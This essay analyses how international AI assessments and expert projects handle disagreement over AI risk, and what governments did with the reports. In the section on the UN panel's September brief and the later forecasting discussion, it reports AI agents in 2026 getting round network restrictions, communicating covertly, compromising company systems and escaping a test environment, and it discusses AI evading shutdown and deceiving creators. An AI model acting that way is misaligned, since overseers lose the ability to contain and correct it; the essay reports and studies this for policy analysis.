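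The most precise statement about expert disagreement is in a footnote on page 34. It describes a large study that asked economists, AI researchers and others to forecast American productivity growth up to 2030 under different scenarios for AI progress. Most of the disagreement remained when people considered the same scenario. For example, two economists might both assume rapid progress, but one expects growth of 0.5% a year and the other 3%. They disagree about how the economy absorbs AI, so settling how fast AI will improve would not resolve their disagreement.

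Bengio gave nearly the opposite explanation at the launch. He said that when economists disagree, it is typically because they have "a different mental picture of where AI will go". He was talking about jobs, perhaps over a longer period, so both statements could be true. But a government would plan its research differently depending on which one it believed, and the report does not compare the two explanations.

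### Disputes missing from the report

At the same briefing, Bengio said that some researchers think AI has reached a plateau. He said there was no evidence for that, but granted that companies' progress could stall as early as the next month. The July report leaves out those researchers' view. The panel writes that progress "has not slowed down and is potentially accelerating", and describes a single path that leads to self-improving agents in the long term. It mentions shortages of energy and good data as obstacles. The Safety Report's four scenarios, which include a stall, give a better picture of what experts think.

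The panel treats loss of control similarly. It writes that the risk grows significantly as AI systems gain more freedom to act, and that present oversight can't manage it adequately. It does not mention the experts who consider the danger implausible, although every edition of the Safety Report does. The panel also leaves loss of control out of the seven areas in which it says it can't yet draw confident conclusions. It calls those areas examples, so it isn't claiming certainty about loss of control, but the omission is odd because two Turing Award winners publicly contradict each other on the question.

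The panel words some of its policy positions as findings, which makes disputes about them hard to see. Although it must not prescribe policy, it writes that the "most urgent governance shift required" is from moderating content to regulating how systems are designed. Ressa called this the strongest directional claim in the report. Whether that shift is more urgent than, for example, stronger competition law depends partly on values, and readers can't tell whether all 40 members consider it the most urgent. The panel also calls a UN platform "one promising option" for talks between AI companies, governments and scientists, but doesn't give the case against it.

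UN officials then presented the results as firmer than they were. In the press release from the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, Amandeep Gill, who coordinates the secretariat, said the findings on unequal benefits were now "independently verified, and impossible to set aside". The panel had reviewed existing studies, many from wealthy countries, but had not repeated the research to verify them.

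### The September brief

The panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, as an "advance unedited version", while world leaders were meeting in New York.

A brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined the breach of Hugging Face's systems. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions, communicated when they were supposed to be separate, and compromised parts of both companies' systems. According to the brief's web page, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, no person directed the individual steps. The panel used the two companies' disclosures, an investigation by the evaluation group METR, and wider research.

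The panel found that more capable agents may be better at finding loopholes and hiding what they do, and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. It reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options but did not recommend any.

The brief separates the 2026 incident from what more capable agents might do later. The panel had records and an outside investigation of the incident. It also examined how the same mechanisms could cause more serious harm in the future, but did not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control. This separation lets people accept the account of the incident without sharing the concern about the future.

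The press release blurs the distinction somewhat. It states that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is a broad conclusion to draw from one company's failure, even with other research supporting it. Most journalists and officials will read the release first and may never read the brief.

The brief also includes the disagreement that was missing in July. The panel writes that some experts find human marginalisation or extinction plausible, while others "dismiss these scenarios as highly unlikely", and that no reliable estimate exists. Like the Safety Report's wording, this is weak because it omits the size of each group and its reasons, but governments that read the brief will at least know that the dispute exists.

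### Objections from outside

None of the panel's 40 members appears to have publicly objected to the brief. The most detailed criticism came from outside the panel. Tucker and colleagues objected to the brief's choice of incident, its framing and its proposed solutions, and to the panel's lack of transparency.

They argue that the system "did exactly what it was built to do". Its developers gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced few rules, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result.

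Tucker and colleagues also object to the panel's language. The panel wrote that words such as "goal" and "cheat" were shorthand for observable behaviour and did not imply a humanlike mind. But it also wrote that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward to benefit the group, and repeated the agents' own word for this, "sacrifice". Tucker and colleagues reply that a model's written reasoning only reflects what text is plausible given its training and the situation, so nobody should treat it as evidence of a motive.

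This complaint predated the brief. Three weeks earlier, Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, endorsed the consciousness researcher Anil Seth's criticism of a popular retelling of the incident that described the agents as secret civilisations. Seth accepted that the agents "did unexpectedly bad things" and that testing had to improve.

The objection to "willingly" is fair, because the word adds a motive that the panel's own caveat had ruled out, but the panel's concern remains. If what agents write helps predict what they do next, investigators have good reason to study it, whether or not there is any intention behind the words. Company negligence and misaligned agents could also both have contributed to the same breach.

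Tucker and colleagues' criticism of the sentence about extinction is less convincing. They say the panel adopted a "presumed neutral position" that served to justify concern, when corporate liability was already reason enough to act. That may be good advice for a legislator, but the panel has a mandate to document disagreements, and leaving out the best-known one would have made the brief less complete. The panel did discuss liability, noting that courts would face hard questions about causation, reasonable care and losses too large for one firm to pay.

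### The Oxford proposal

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) proposed a design with formal routes for dissent four months before the Assembly created the panel. The researchers, from the University of Oxford and elsewhere, were responding to an early draft of the resolution. That draft had a 40-member advisory committee, whose members would serve in a personal capacity, and a separate committee of 20 experts.

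They wanted to replace the advisory committee with a council of 40 member states. A committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to industry or governments would write the annual report by consensus, using material from four specialised working groups. The council would then review it under these rules:

- Any member state could add a footnote of dissent.
- Changing the experts' wording would take a two-thirds majority.
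- Approving the report would also take two-thirds, if the council could not reach consensus.

With 40 states voting, a two-thirds majority is 27 votes. Unlike in the IPCC, no government could hold up a sentence alone, and 14 states that supported the experts' wording could block changes to it. But 14 states could also block approval of the whole report.

The Assembly kept the number 40 but gave the seats to experts, and created no council of states with power over the text. Nobody has tried the Oxford design, but it would probably have shown governments' objections more clearly. The United States, which voted against the panel, could have used a footnote to dispute a particular finding if it had won a seat on the council. Readers would have learned about politics from such footnotes, but only sometimes about science. The passage on elections would have been an obvious target for governments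 that disliked how it described their own elections.

The proposal did less for individual scientists. States could add footnotes, and so could advisory councils representing industry and civil society if their members were unanimous, but an expert who lost an argument within the writing committee could not. Instead, a norm that the report should include "all credible positions" on an issue would have protected that expert. This norm is the part of the proposal most relevant to mapping disagreement. The UN panel could still adopt it without any change to the resolution, but it would need to decide who judges whether a position is credible.

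### A check or an echo?

| | UN panel | Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Since 2026, emerging risks of general-purpose AI |
| Source of mandate | General Assembly resolution | Governments at the Bletchley Park summit |
| Who picks the experts | The Secretary-General recommends and the Assembly appoints | The chair picks writers and senior advisers, and governments name the Expert Advisory Panel |
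| Control of the text | The panel as a whole | The chair, under the 2024 rules |
| What the disclaimer implies | Broad agreement among members | No necessary agreement |
| Signed dissent | None published | Two notes, both in 2024 |

Governments now have two international assessments of AI, and how much more confident a reader should be when they agree depends on how independently they reached their answers. Suppose each gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right. If they work independently, both will be right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so an answer they share is right about 94% of the time. If one copies its answers from the other, a shared answer is still right only 80% of the time.

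At least four people serve on both the UN panel and the Safety Report: Bengio, Balaraman Ravindran of India, Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany. These four are only a tenth of the panel, but Bengio co-chairs it and also led the Safety Report. His public campaigning makes his dual role more sensitive than those of the other three.

The shared sources matter more. The panel's July report cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* in seven places, on subjects as different as the mathematics olympiad and the misuse of open models. (The reference list includes it twice, under two numbers.) The panel also makes the evidence dilemma a central theme and uses the same name for it. A claim that appears in both documents may therefore rest on a single piece of evidence. Even two teams that had never met would share some errors if they relied on the same research.

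Still, the panel brings in people and subjects that the Safety Report lacks. Its members come from 37 countries, eight of them African, whereas the Safety Report's writers work mostly for American or British organisations. The panel gives examples of machine translation from English into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides". A team that studies the most advanced models mostly in English could easily miss that kind of danger. On languages, children's rights and farming, the panel mostly adds to the Safety Report, and the two overlap too little for either body to check much of the other's work.

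Comparing the two documents lets readers check each against the other on the subjects they share. The Safety Report shows that experts are divided over loss of control, which the panel left out in July. The panel's footnote on productivity is a reason to doubt that economists disagree mainly because they expect different things of AI, an explanation to which the Safety Report gives some weight. Neither body has published a list of the points on which it differs from the other. Such a list would take up very little space in the panel's next annual report, which is due in time for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

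## Have other methods brought disagreeing experts closer?

The large assessments record what experts already think. A few smaller projects have put experts who disagree in direct contact to see whether they would change their views, or have tried to find a statement they could all sign.

### Eight weeks of argument about extinction

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 "skeptics" and 11 "concerned" participants for the study, which they describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

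The sceptics had all taken part in the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, where they put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% and gave good reasons. Nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. The researchers filled the concerned group by looking for people likely to put that chance above 10%. They began with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalists who knew the subject.

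The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. Participants debated on an online forum and had a video call every two weeks with someone from the opposing group, in which each had to summarise the other's views. The sceptics also received a reading list on AI risk and could question experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British research agency. Rosenberg and colleagues mention no similar programme presenting the sceptical case to the concerned group, so the study was a better test of whether sceptics would change their minds than of whether concerned participants would.

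Hardly anyone changed their mind. The estimates below are for an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100. The researchers defined this as extinction, or a collapse that leaves fewer than a million people or a tiny world economy for at least a million years.

| | Sceptics, before | Sceptics, after | Concerned, before | Concerned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
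| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

Even the fall from 25% to 20% had little to do with the sceptics. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring. The strict definition of a catastrophe doesn't explain the gap either, since the medians were still 1% and 32% when the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years.

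At the end of this study, participants wrote down the other side's best arguments, and their versions closely matched what their opponents had written. This is moderate evidence against the suspicion, held by critics of the 2022 tournament, that the two sides simply didn't understand each other.

Stalemates like this are common in other sciences too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects, found that about 34% reported changing their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated.

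### What would change their minds

The participants spent much of their time looking for "cruxes", events that would change their estimates if they happened. A good crux needs a reasonable chance of happening as well as a large effect. The researchers and participants came up with about 250 ideas, and the participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them and longer ones on four. Nearly all the questions resolve by 2030. These are some of the median answers:

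| Event | Chance: sceptics / concerned | Sceptics' risk estimate if it happens / if not | Concerned group's estimate if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 1% / 25% | 1% / 0.10% | 25% / 22.8% |
| Superforecasters change their views on AI risk | 5% / 30% | 1% / 0.02% | 28% / 16.7% |
| Respected alignment researchers change theirs | 3% / 20% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 6% / 32.4% |
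| Major powers go to war | 2% / 11.5% | 0.20% / 0.12% | 40% / 18.9% |
| AI heavily influences a democratic election | 0.3% / 2% | 1% / 0.10% | 20% / 20.9% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 20% / 10% | 0.12% / 0.10% | 20% / 23.8% |

The question in the top row, which named the evaluation group METR or a similar body, did the most to bring the two sides together. Sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration. If years of progress passed without one by 2030, the concerned group would become a little less worried. Even so, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

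Part of the reason is that someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently expect to become much more worried. If they thought they had a 20% chance of ending up at 1% or higher, their estimate today should already be at least 0.2%. So the 5% figure measures how far people *expect* evidence to move them, and a surprise could move them much further.

The two sides also wanted different evidence. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about alignment, the work of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power. Whether AI speeds up economic growth by 2030 and whether governments require tests before a model's release are popular subjects of debate, but neither made any difference to the typical member of either group. It did matter to both groups whether their own peers changed their minds. That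 may be deference, though Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people would take it as a sign that surprising new information had appeared.

### What has happened since 2023

Most of the questions stay open until 2030, so there is no final score yet, but some events are already relevant to them. In 2026, OpenAI's AI produced new mathematical results, which neither group had thought likely even by 2030. By the groups' own account, this should barely change anyone's estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

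OpenAI's agents also escaped from a test environment that summer, and METR investigated. The escape is a step towards the scenario in the evaluators' question, but that scenario requires an AI that can replicate, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

The election question shows that a crux can also fail when experts disagree about whether the event has happened. According to the UN panel's July 2026 report, they disagree about whether AI has already interfered in elections. Sceptics had said that such an event would raise their estimate tenfold, but they would first have to accept that it had happened. Rosenberg and colleagues foresaw a version of this problem. When asked to imagine an AI resisting shutdown, a worried person may picture it defying a government, while a sceptic may picture something that only technically meets the definition.

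In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the specialists expected it in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, so both groups predicted too late a date, and the superforecasters were off by more. This one result doesn't show that the specialists are right about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* proposes checking more generally, once the 2030 questions resolve, whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold systematically different views on existential risk. If they do, that would be a reason to trust some estimates more than others.

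### What the gap consists of

The groups agreed more closely on some other questions than in their headline numbers. Both thought AI would very likely outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 (the sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%). The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable.

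Much of the dispute is about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The two groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

Rosenberg and colleagues traced some of this disagreement to outlooks that have nothing to do with AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as ours, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. Both are reasonable starting points, and it is hard to think of an experiment that would show which is better.

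The sceptics still took the risk seriously. One argued that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity are both "too damn high" and warrant the same policies.

The study was small, and the researchers chose participants because their views were far apart, so it can't show how experts in general would respond. The journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), has a more modest subtitle, which replaces the "potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration with its "limits".

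### Opponents who wrote a text together

In April 2025, two widely read essays described incompatible futures. "AI 2027", co-written by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, depicted AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent within a few years. "AI as Normal Technology", by the Safety Report contributors Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued that change would be slow.

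That July, people from both sides spent two days at a workshop hosted by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington. They looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which the others rewrote until they were satisfied it represented their views. Asterisk published it in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Several of its 11 points depend on "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best people can, but faster and more cheaply.

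| What they agreed on | What they left open |
|---|---|
| Until strong AGI exists, AI is a normal technology | Whether today's methods lead to strong AGI |
| If strong AGI arrives within a decade, the world won't be normal | Whether it will: one side thinks it more likely than not, the other expects slow learning from real-world use to set the pace |
| AI will soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks | How much those scores reveal about doing a real job |
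| In 2029, AI may still fail at simple errands, and strong AGI probably won't have arrived | Whether such failures last five to ten years or much longer |
| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | How much more it could matter |
| Alignment is unsolved, so people should treat every system as possibly misaligned | Whether other controls would still work on strong AGI |
| AI must not control critical systems on its own | Whether it could later, once proven safe |
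| Developers should be transparent and accept independent audits | – |
| Governments need their own technical expertise | – |
| It is generally good for AI to spread through the economy | – |
| Rapid AI self-improvement in secret would be dangerous | Whether self-improvement would be rapid at all |

The second row is the most valuable because Narayanan and Kapoor say plainly what would prove them wrong, as few others in the public dispute have. They accept that if strong AGI is in use within ten years, their view "has failed and/or is no longer useful".

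Much of the remaining agreement is less of a concession than it looks. The three "AI 2027" authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, so they agreed "only barely" that it would probably not arrive before 2029. A statement about the next few years was easy for them to sign because their main disagreement is about the period just after that. Participants in the forecasting tournament likewise broadly agreed on short-term developments but disagreed deeply about extinction.

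Opponents can also agree on a forecast that turns out to be wrong. All of them expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Within a year of publication, OpenAI's AI had produced new mathematics. The forecast already looks too cautious, though one could object that mathematics isn't quite science or that people chose the problems.

The joint text also left open what governments should do. In July 2026, the "AI 2027" group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The proposal also calls for more openness from AI companies, which the joint text supports. But the joint text doesn't mention a delay, and people who doubt that superintelligence is coming would have little reason to seek one.

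Narayanan and Kapoor's guide to their essay, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, has sections on why a "middle ground" is hard to find and on how hard it is to understand one worldview while committed to another. The 2023 participants could summarise each other's arguments well but still weren't persuaded.

Others have tried to find common ground on the opponents' behalf. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) propose two aims for a polarised debate: a world in which people keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI, and enough stability between rival powers to build it. Hardly anyone would object to either aim, but unlike the Asterisk text, the paper doesn't commit any of the opponents to anything.

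### The Chinese and Western scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together AI scientists from China and the West. Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first meeting near Oxford in October 2023. It aimed partly to lay the foundations for cooperation "to prevent worst-case outcomes" (*Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety*, 2023). The participants said in a statement that AI may pose an existential risk (CHAI, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*).

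Each later meeting also produced a signed statement:

| Meeting | What the signatories said |
|---|---|
| Beijing, March 2024 | AI must not copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, deceive its creators, or help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |
| Venice, September 2024 | AI safety is a "global public good", and states should prepare together for emergencies and pay for ways to verify safety claims |
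| Shanghai, July 2025 | Some AI systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control, so the world needs red lines that can be verified |
| London, 2026 | States should work together against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The statements became more practical over time. The Beijing red lines were prohibitions, such as the rule that no system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", quoted in Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. Six months later, the Venice signatories gave national authorities the job of enforcement, saying that developers must show their own country's authorities that their systems won't cross such lines, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

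The signatories in London made a checkable forecast, warning that within a year, groups with minimal technical skill would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states have now, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). They treated biological misuse as the next danger and loss of control as one that may come after it.

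The signatories include computer scientists, company executives and people with experience of government, such as the former Chinese diplomat Fu Ying and the former Irish president Mary Robinson. The lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* show that 21 of the 32 people who signed in Shanghai had signed an earlier statement. Six people signed all of the first four statements, and two of those six run organisations that have convened the meetings. LeCun, Marcus, Narayanan and Kapoor are on none of the four lists.

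This means the signatures can't show how common the concern is among AI researchers. If only a fifth of researchers in China and a fifth in the West feared losing control of AI, organisers could still invite 15 people from each of those fifths and get 30 signatures on a strong statement. They could get the same statement and the same number of signatures if four-fifths of researchers had that fear.

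Selection also affects the wording. The Shanghai signatories declared that AI systems already show a "propensity" to undermine control. Seven months later, the Safety Report described similar experiments but added that models usually fail in basic ways or get caught. Bengio signed the Shanghai statement and led the report, but the report, which had to satisfy a wider range of readers, was more careful.

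The dialogues do show, as no survey could, that Chinese and Western scientists who share this concern can also agree on remedies. Such agreement was far from certain, since red lines and verification touch on national security. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN agency ITU, credits unofficial meetings like these with informing official negotiations.

### A conference as the meeting place

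In 2025, Rishi Bommasani proposed a forum that wouldn't choose its members for their concern about AI. Researchers produce evidence and the Safety Report summarises it, but Bommasani argues that nobody forms a consensus about it. The AI summits are too political to do this. At the 2023 summit, the American vice president, Kamala Harris, spoke of addressing "the full spectrum of AI risk", and at the 2025 summit her successor, JD Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety.

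Bommasani suggests NeurIPS, which more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. The paper proposes three cheap trials: a year-round working group, a track for papers that try to resolve conflicting evidence, and debates at the conference, with surveys of researchers before and after it.

Bommasani gives three replies to the objection that AI researchers are too divided. First, climate scientists also disagreed vehemently and reached a consensus only through sustained effort. Second, people with opposed views can still want the same things, such as better measurement. Third, where they are uncertain, they can agree on how to reduce the uncertainty, as with marginal risk.

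The comparison with climate science is the weakest of the three answers. Climate scientists had a growing record of measurements to argue over, whereas the 2023 participants could hardly find a question whose answer by 2030 would bring them together. Eight weeks is short compared with decades of work, but the result gives little reason to think that effort alone will bring experts closer. The other two answers, which work by setting aside the question that divides people most, are stronger, and the Asterisk text and the Singapore Consensus both support them.

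Bommasani's examples fit this reading. The EU's AI Act requires some developers to test their models by methods "reflecting the state of the art", but scientists haven't agreed which methods those are. Laws also need a threshold for deciding which models to cover, and researchers disagree about whether the computing power used in training is a good basis for one, a poor basis, or useful only in combination with other measures. A conference could plausibly narrow both disputes, and regulators would benefit. Bommasani would leave out ideological questions, such as whether regulating AI now is a good idea.

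NeurIPS also has a conflict of interest, because it depends heavily on funding from the AI industry and many of its attendees work in the industry. Bommasani thinks the conference's existing rules for reviewing papers show how to manage this conflict. That may be too hopeful, since a company has much more at stake in a legal threshold than in one paper.

### What these methods add

An adversarial collaboration can test explanations for a disagreement. In 2023, the researchers watched people hear each other out and concluded that misunderstanding was unlikely to be the main cause of their disagreement. A reader of the Safety Report can't tell whether its experts would still differ after such a discussion. The researchers could also find out in advance which evidence each side would accept, so that funders don't pay for studies that would persuade nobody.

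People who sign a joint text are accountable for everything it says. Narayanan and Kapoor also help with the Safety Report, but because of its disclaimer, nobody can hold them to any sentence in it. Scientists at the international dialogues can make demands, which the Safety Report's rules forbid, and can present them directly to officials, as they did in Beijing and Shanghai. A conference could ask thousands of researchers the same questions every year to see whether a debate had changed their views, without a chair choosing who takes part.

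The Safety Report's chair could use the easiest of these methods without changing the report's structure, because its advisers already include experts who disagree with each other. The chair could ask Hinton and Narayanan for two signed pages on loss of control, setting out what each expects by 2030 and what would change his mind.

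## What have governments done with the reports?

Governments have often mentioned the assessments but made little use of them. Ministers named the Safety Report at the Seoul summit in May 2024 but left it out of the Paris summit's statement nine months later. By 2026, UN officials were talking mostly about their own panel. Nobody appears to have documented a law or official decision that changed because of the reports' findings.

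### Seoul, May 2024

The interim edition came out the week before the AI Seoul Summit so that it could inform the talks, according to the UK government's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and the EU "note the publication" of the report and resolve to work together on future ones. China took part in the summit but did not sign.

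Diplomats use "note" to acknowledge a document without endorsing it. Governments had fought over much the same distinction with the IPCC's 2018 report. The British hosts were warmer in their press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, where they said the AI report would "continue to underpin" a shared approach to the science.

The ministers recognised two severe risks from advanced AI. It might help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Bengio's interim edition had found no strong evidence that existing AI posed the biological risk, and had recorded a three-way split among experts over loss of control. The ministers didn't contradict either point, because they wrote only about what a "potential" capability could do, but they left out the split. They acknowledged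 the evidence dilemma by calling for more data on the most capable AI agents while accepting that governments and companies had to prevent misuse in the meantime.

The resemblance is weak evidence that the report shaped the text. Governments usually negotiate such statements for weeks, and the report had been public for only a few days. Some officials had read it earlier as members of the Expert Advisory Panel, so it could have influenced the text, but nobody has said that it did.

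A smaller group, made up of the EU and ten countries including the United States, was more specific about the report's purpose. They signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), in which, according to Digital Policy Alert, they agreed to align their policies through shared understandings and reports such as this one.

The 27 countries also planned to identify thresholds at which the risks from an AI model would be severe without safeguards, and to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

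### Paris, February 2025

The first full edition of Bengio's Safety Report appeared on 29 January 2025, 12 days before the Paris summit opened. According to the UK government, the summit included a presentation of the report. In the joint statement of the AI Action Summit (2025), the signatories named science as one of their three main principles, mentioned the planned UN panel, and praised the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits, but they did not mention the Safety Report.

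They also took up several subjects that the report covered, though without crediting it:

| Subject in the 2025 Safety Report | What the Paris signatories wrote | Own section in the 2026 edition? |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Observatories will study AI's effects on work | Yes |
| Environment | They welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use | No |
| Market power of a few companies | AI policy should avoid market concentration | No |
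| AI research concentrated in a few countries | Developing countries need help to build AI capacity | No |
| Copyright | Global discussions should include intellectual property | No |
| Biological misuse | Nothing | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Nothing | Yes |
| Loss of control | Nothing | Yes |

In the next edition, Bengio and colleagues dropped four of the five subjects in the table that had interested the signatories and kept all three that the signatories had ignored. The report therefore became more specialised in the subjects that governments had been least willing to discuss in Paris. There is no sign that the summit caused this, since Bengio and colleagues explained the narrower scope by pointing to other assessments.

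The signatories did not mention the Seoul thresholds either. They noted only the "voluntary commitments" from the earlier summits, which included promises by 16 companies to publish safety frameworks.

Lack of time explains some of this. Transformer's *Leaked* revealed a draft of the statement dated 30 January, the day after the Safety Report came out, so the diplomats had probably settled much of the text before they could read the final version. Experts told Transformer that the draft, which barely mentioned AI risks, was a "wasted opportunity". But the diplomats had already had the interim edition for eight months. The organisers included the report in the programme but not in the summit's main document, probably by choice.

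### Two refusals to sign

Fifty-eight countries, including China and India, signed the Paris statement, as did the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States and Britain refused (Business Standard, 2025).

In the House of Commons, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, cited concerns about national security and global governance. Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science and technology committee, said it was unclear what those concerns were and feared that the government was weakening its earlier position (quoted by the law firm Wiggin).

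Two weeks earlier, Kyle (2025) had sent Onwurah the Safety Report with a letter that called it "a landmark moment for international collaboration on AI safety". The report covered biological weapons and cyberattacks, which the Paris statement did not, so it would have supported an objection that the statement neglected security. The reasons Kyle gave are too brief to show whether this was his objection.

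The closest thing to an American explanation is Vice President Vance's speech at the summit, in which he described AI as a source of "countless, revolutionary applications". Princeton University's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* describes the speech as a sign that American policy was moving from AI safety to AI opportunity. Before the summit, Transformer had reported that American officials were unlikely to sign.

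Neither refusal rejected the Safety Report, because signing did not mean endorsing it. A government could have accepted every finding and still declined to sign, or signed without reading the report.

### New Delhi, February 2026

The second full edition was meant to inform the summit in India, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report. By then, a UN panel was competing with the report for officials' attention. The General Assembly had appointed the panel eight days before Guterres spoke at a summit session on science. He talked about the panel but did not mention the Safety Report. The transcript is in Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance* (2026).

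Guterres expected the panel to help countries "move from philosophical debates to technical coordination" and called science "a universal language". Bengio, who spoke next, was more cautious, saying that in AI, perhaps unlike climate science, "the scientists themselves don't always agree on what to expect". He thought an assessment should show where scientists agree and disagree, and that policymakers should pay attention to a possible catastrophe even without proof that it will happen.

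Anne Bouverot, France's special envoy for AI, gave the session's best example of why the description of a disagreement matters. Governments may need something like a universal basic income if AI eliminates jobs, but they need training programmes if it changes them. A finance ministry told only that experts disagree about jobs can't tell which outcome to prepare for, or whether to prepare for both.

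Balaraman Ravindran, who serves on both the UN panel and the Safety Report, said that the stories about AI's effects on society "are coming to us from the west" and asked what was happening in India. For an Indian official, the main weakness of an international assessment may be that much of its evidence comes from outside India.

### The missing American name

The United States named a panel member for the 2025 edition, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not include it among the 29 countries that named members. Britain's published list of panel members still included a lawyer from the US Commerce Department in July 2025, so the United States withdrew after that, either during the writing of the new edition or shortly before its publication.

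Bengio confirmed in February 2026 that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. There is no official explanation, and the Commerce Department did not respond when a journalist asked why. Panel members don't endorse the report, so "sign" presumably meant letting the country's name appear in it.

The officials may have disliked something in the text, but the decision also fits a wider retreat from international bodies. The United States left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026, and in February it voted against the members of the UN panel.

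The US government has not refused all cooperation on AI. In June 2026 it hosted a summit on technology supply chains, where it signed a joint statement on AI opportunity with 34 other countries (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). This pattern suggests that it prefers arrangements that it leads and that emphasise growth. A quarrel over a particular finding is therefore less likely, though outsiders cannot rule one out without a statement from Washington.

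The loss of American support is mostly symbolic, because the report does not depend on it and many of the report's writers still work in the United States. But most of the leading AI companies are American, so the US government is best placed to act on the report's findings about them.

### Geneva, July 2026

The UN panel presented its preliminary report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brought together all 193 UN member states on 6 and 7 July. When the report came out the week before, Guterres said, "The science is here. We can no longer say we did not know." UN News' *‘The science is here’* also reports that his message to governments was "do not wait".

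In the six months before the meeting, the organisers collected over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group that put capacity-building first, meaning the skills, computing power and institutions that a country needs to use and govern AI. Most other groups put safety first. This may explain the reception of the Safety Report better than any doubt about its science, because the report focuses on dangers, while many governments most want access to AI.

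The Europeans and the Americans also wanted different things from the meeting. Roberto Viola of the European Commission stressed the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline, while Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, emphasised adoption and economic growth.

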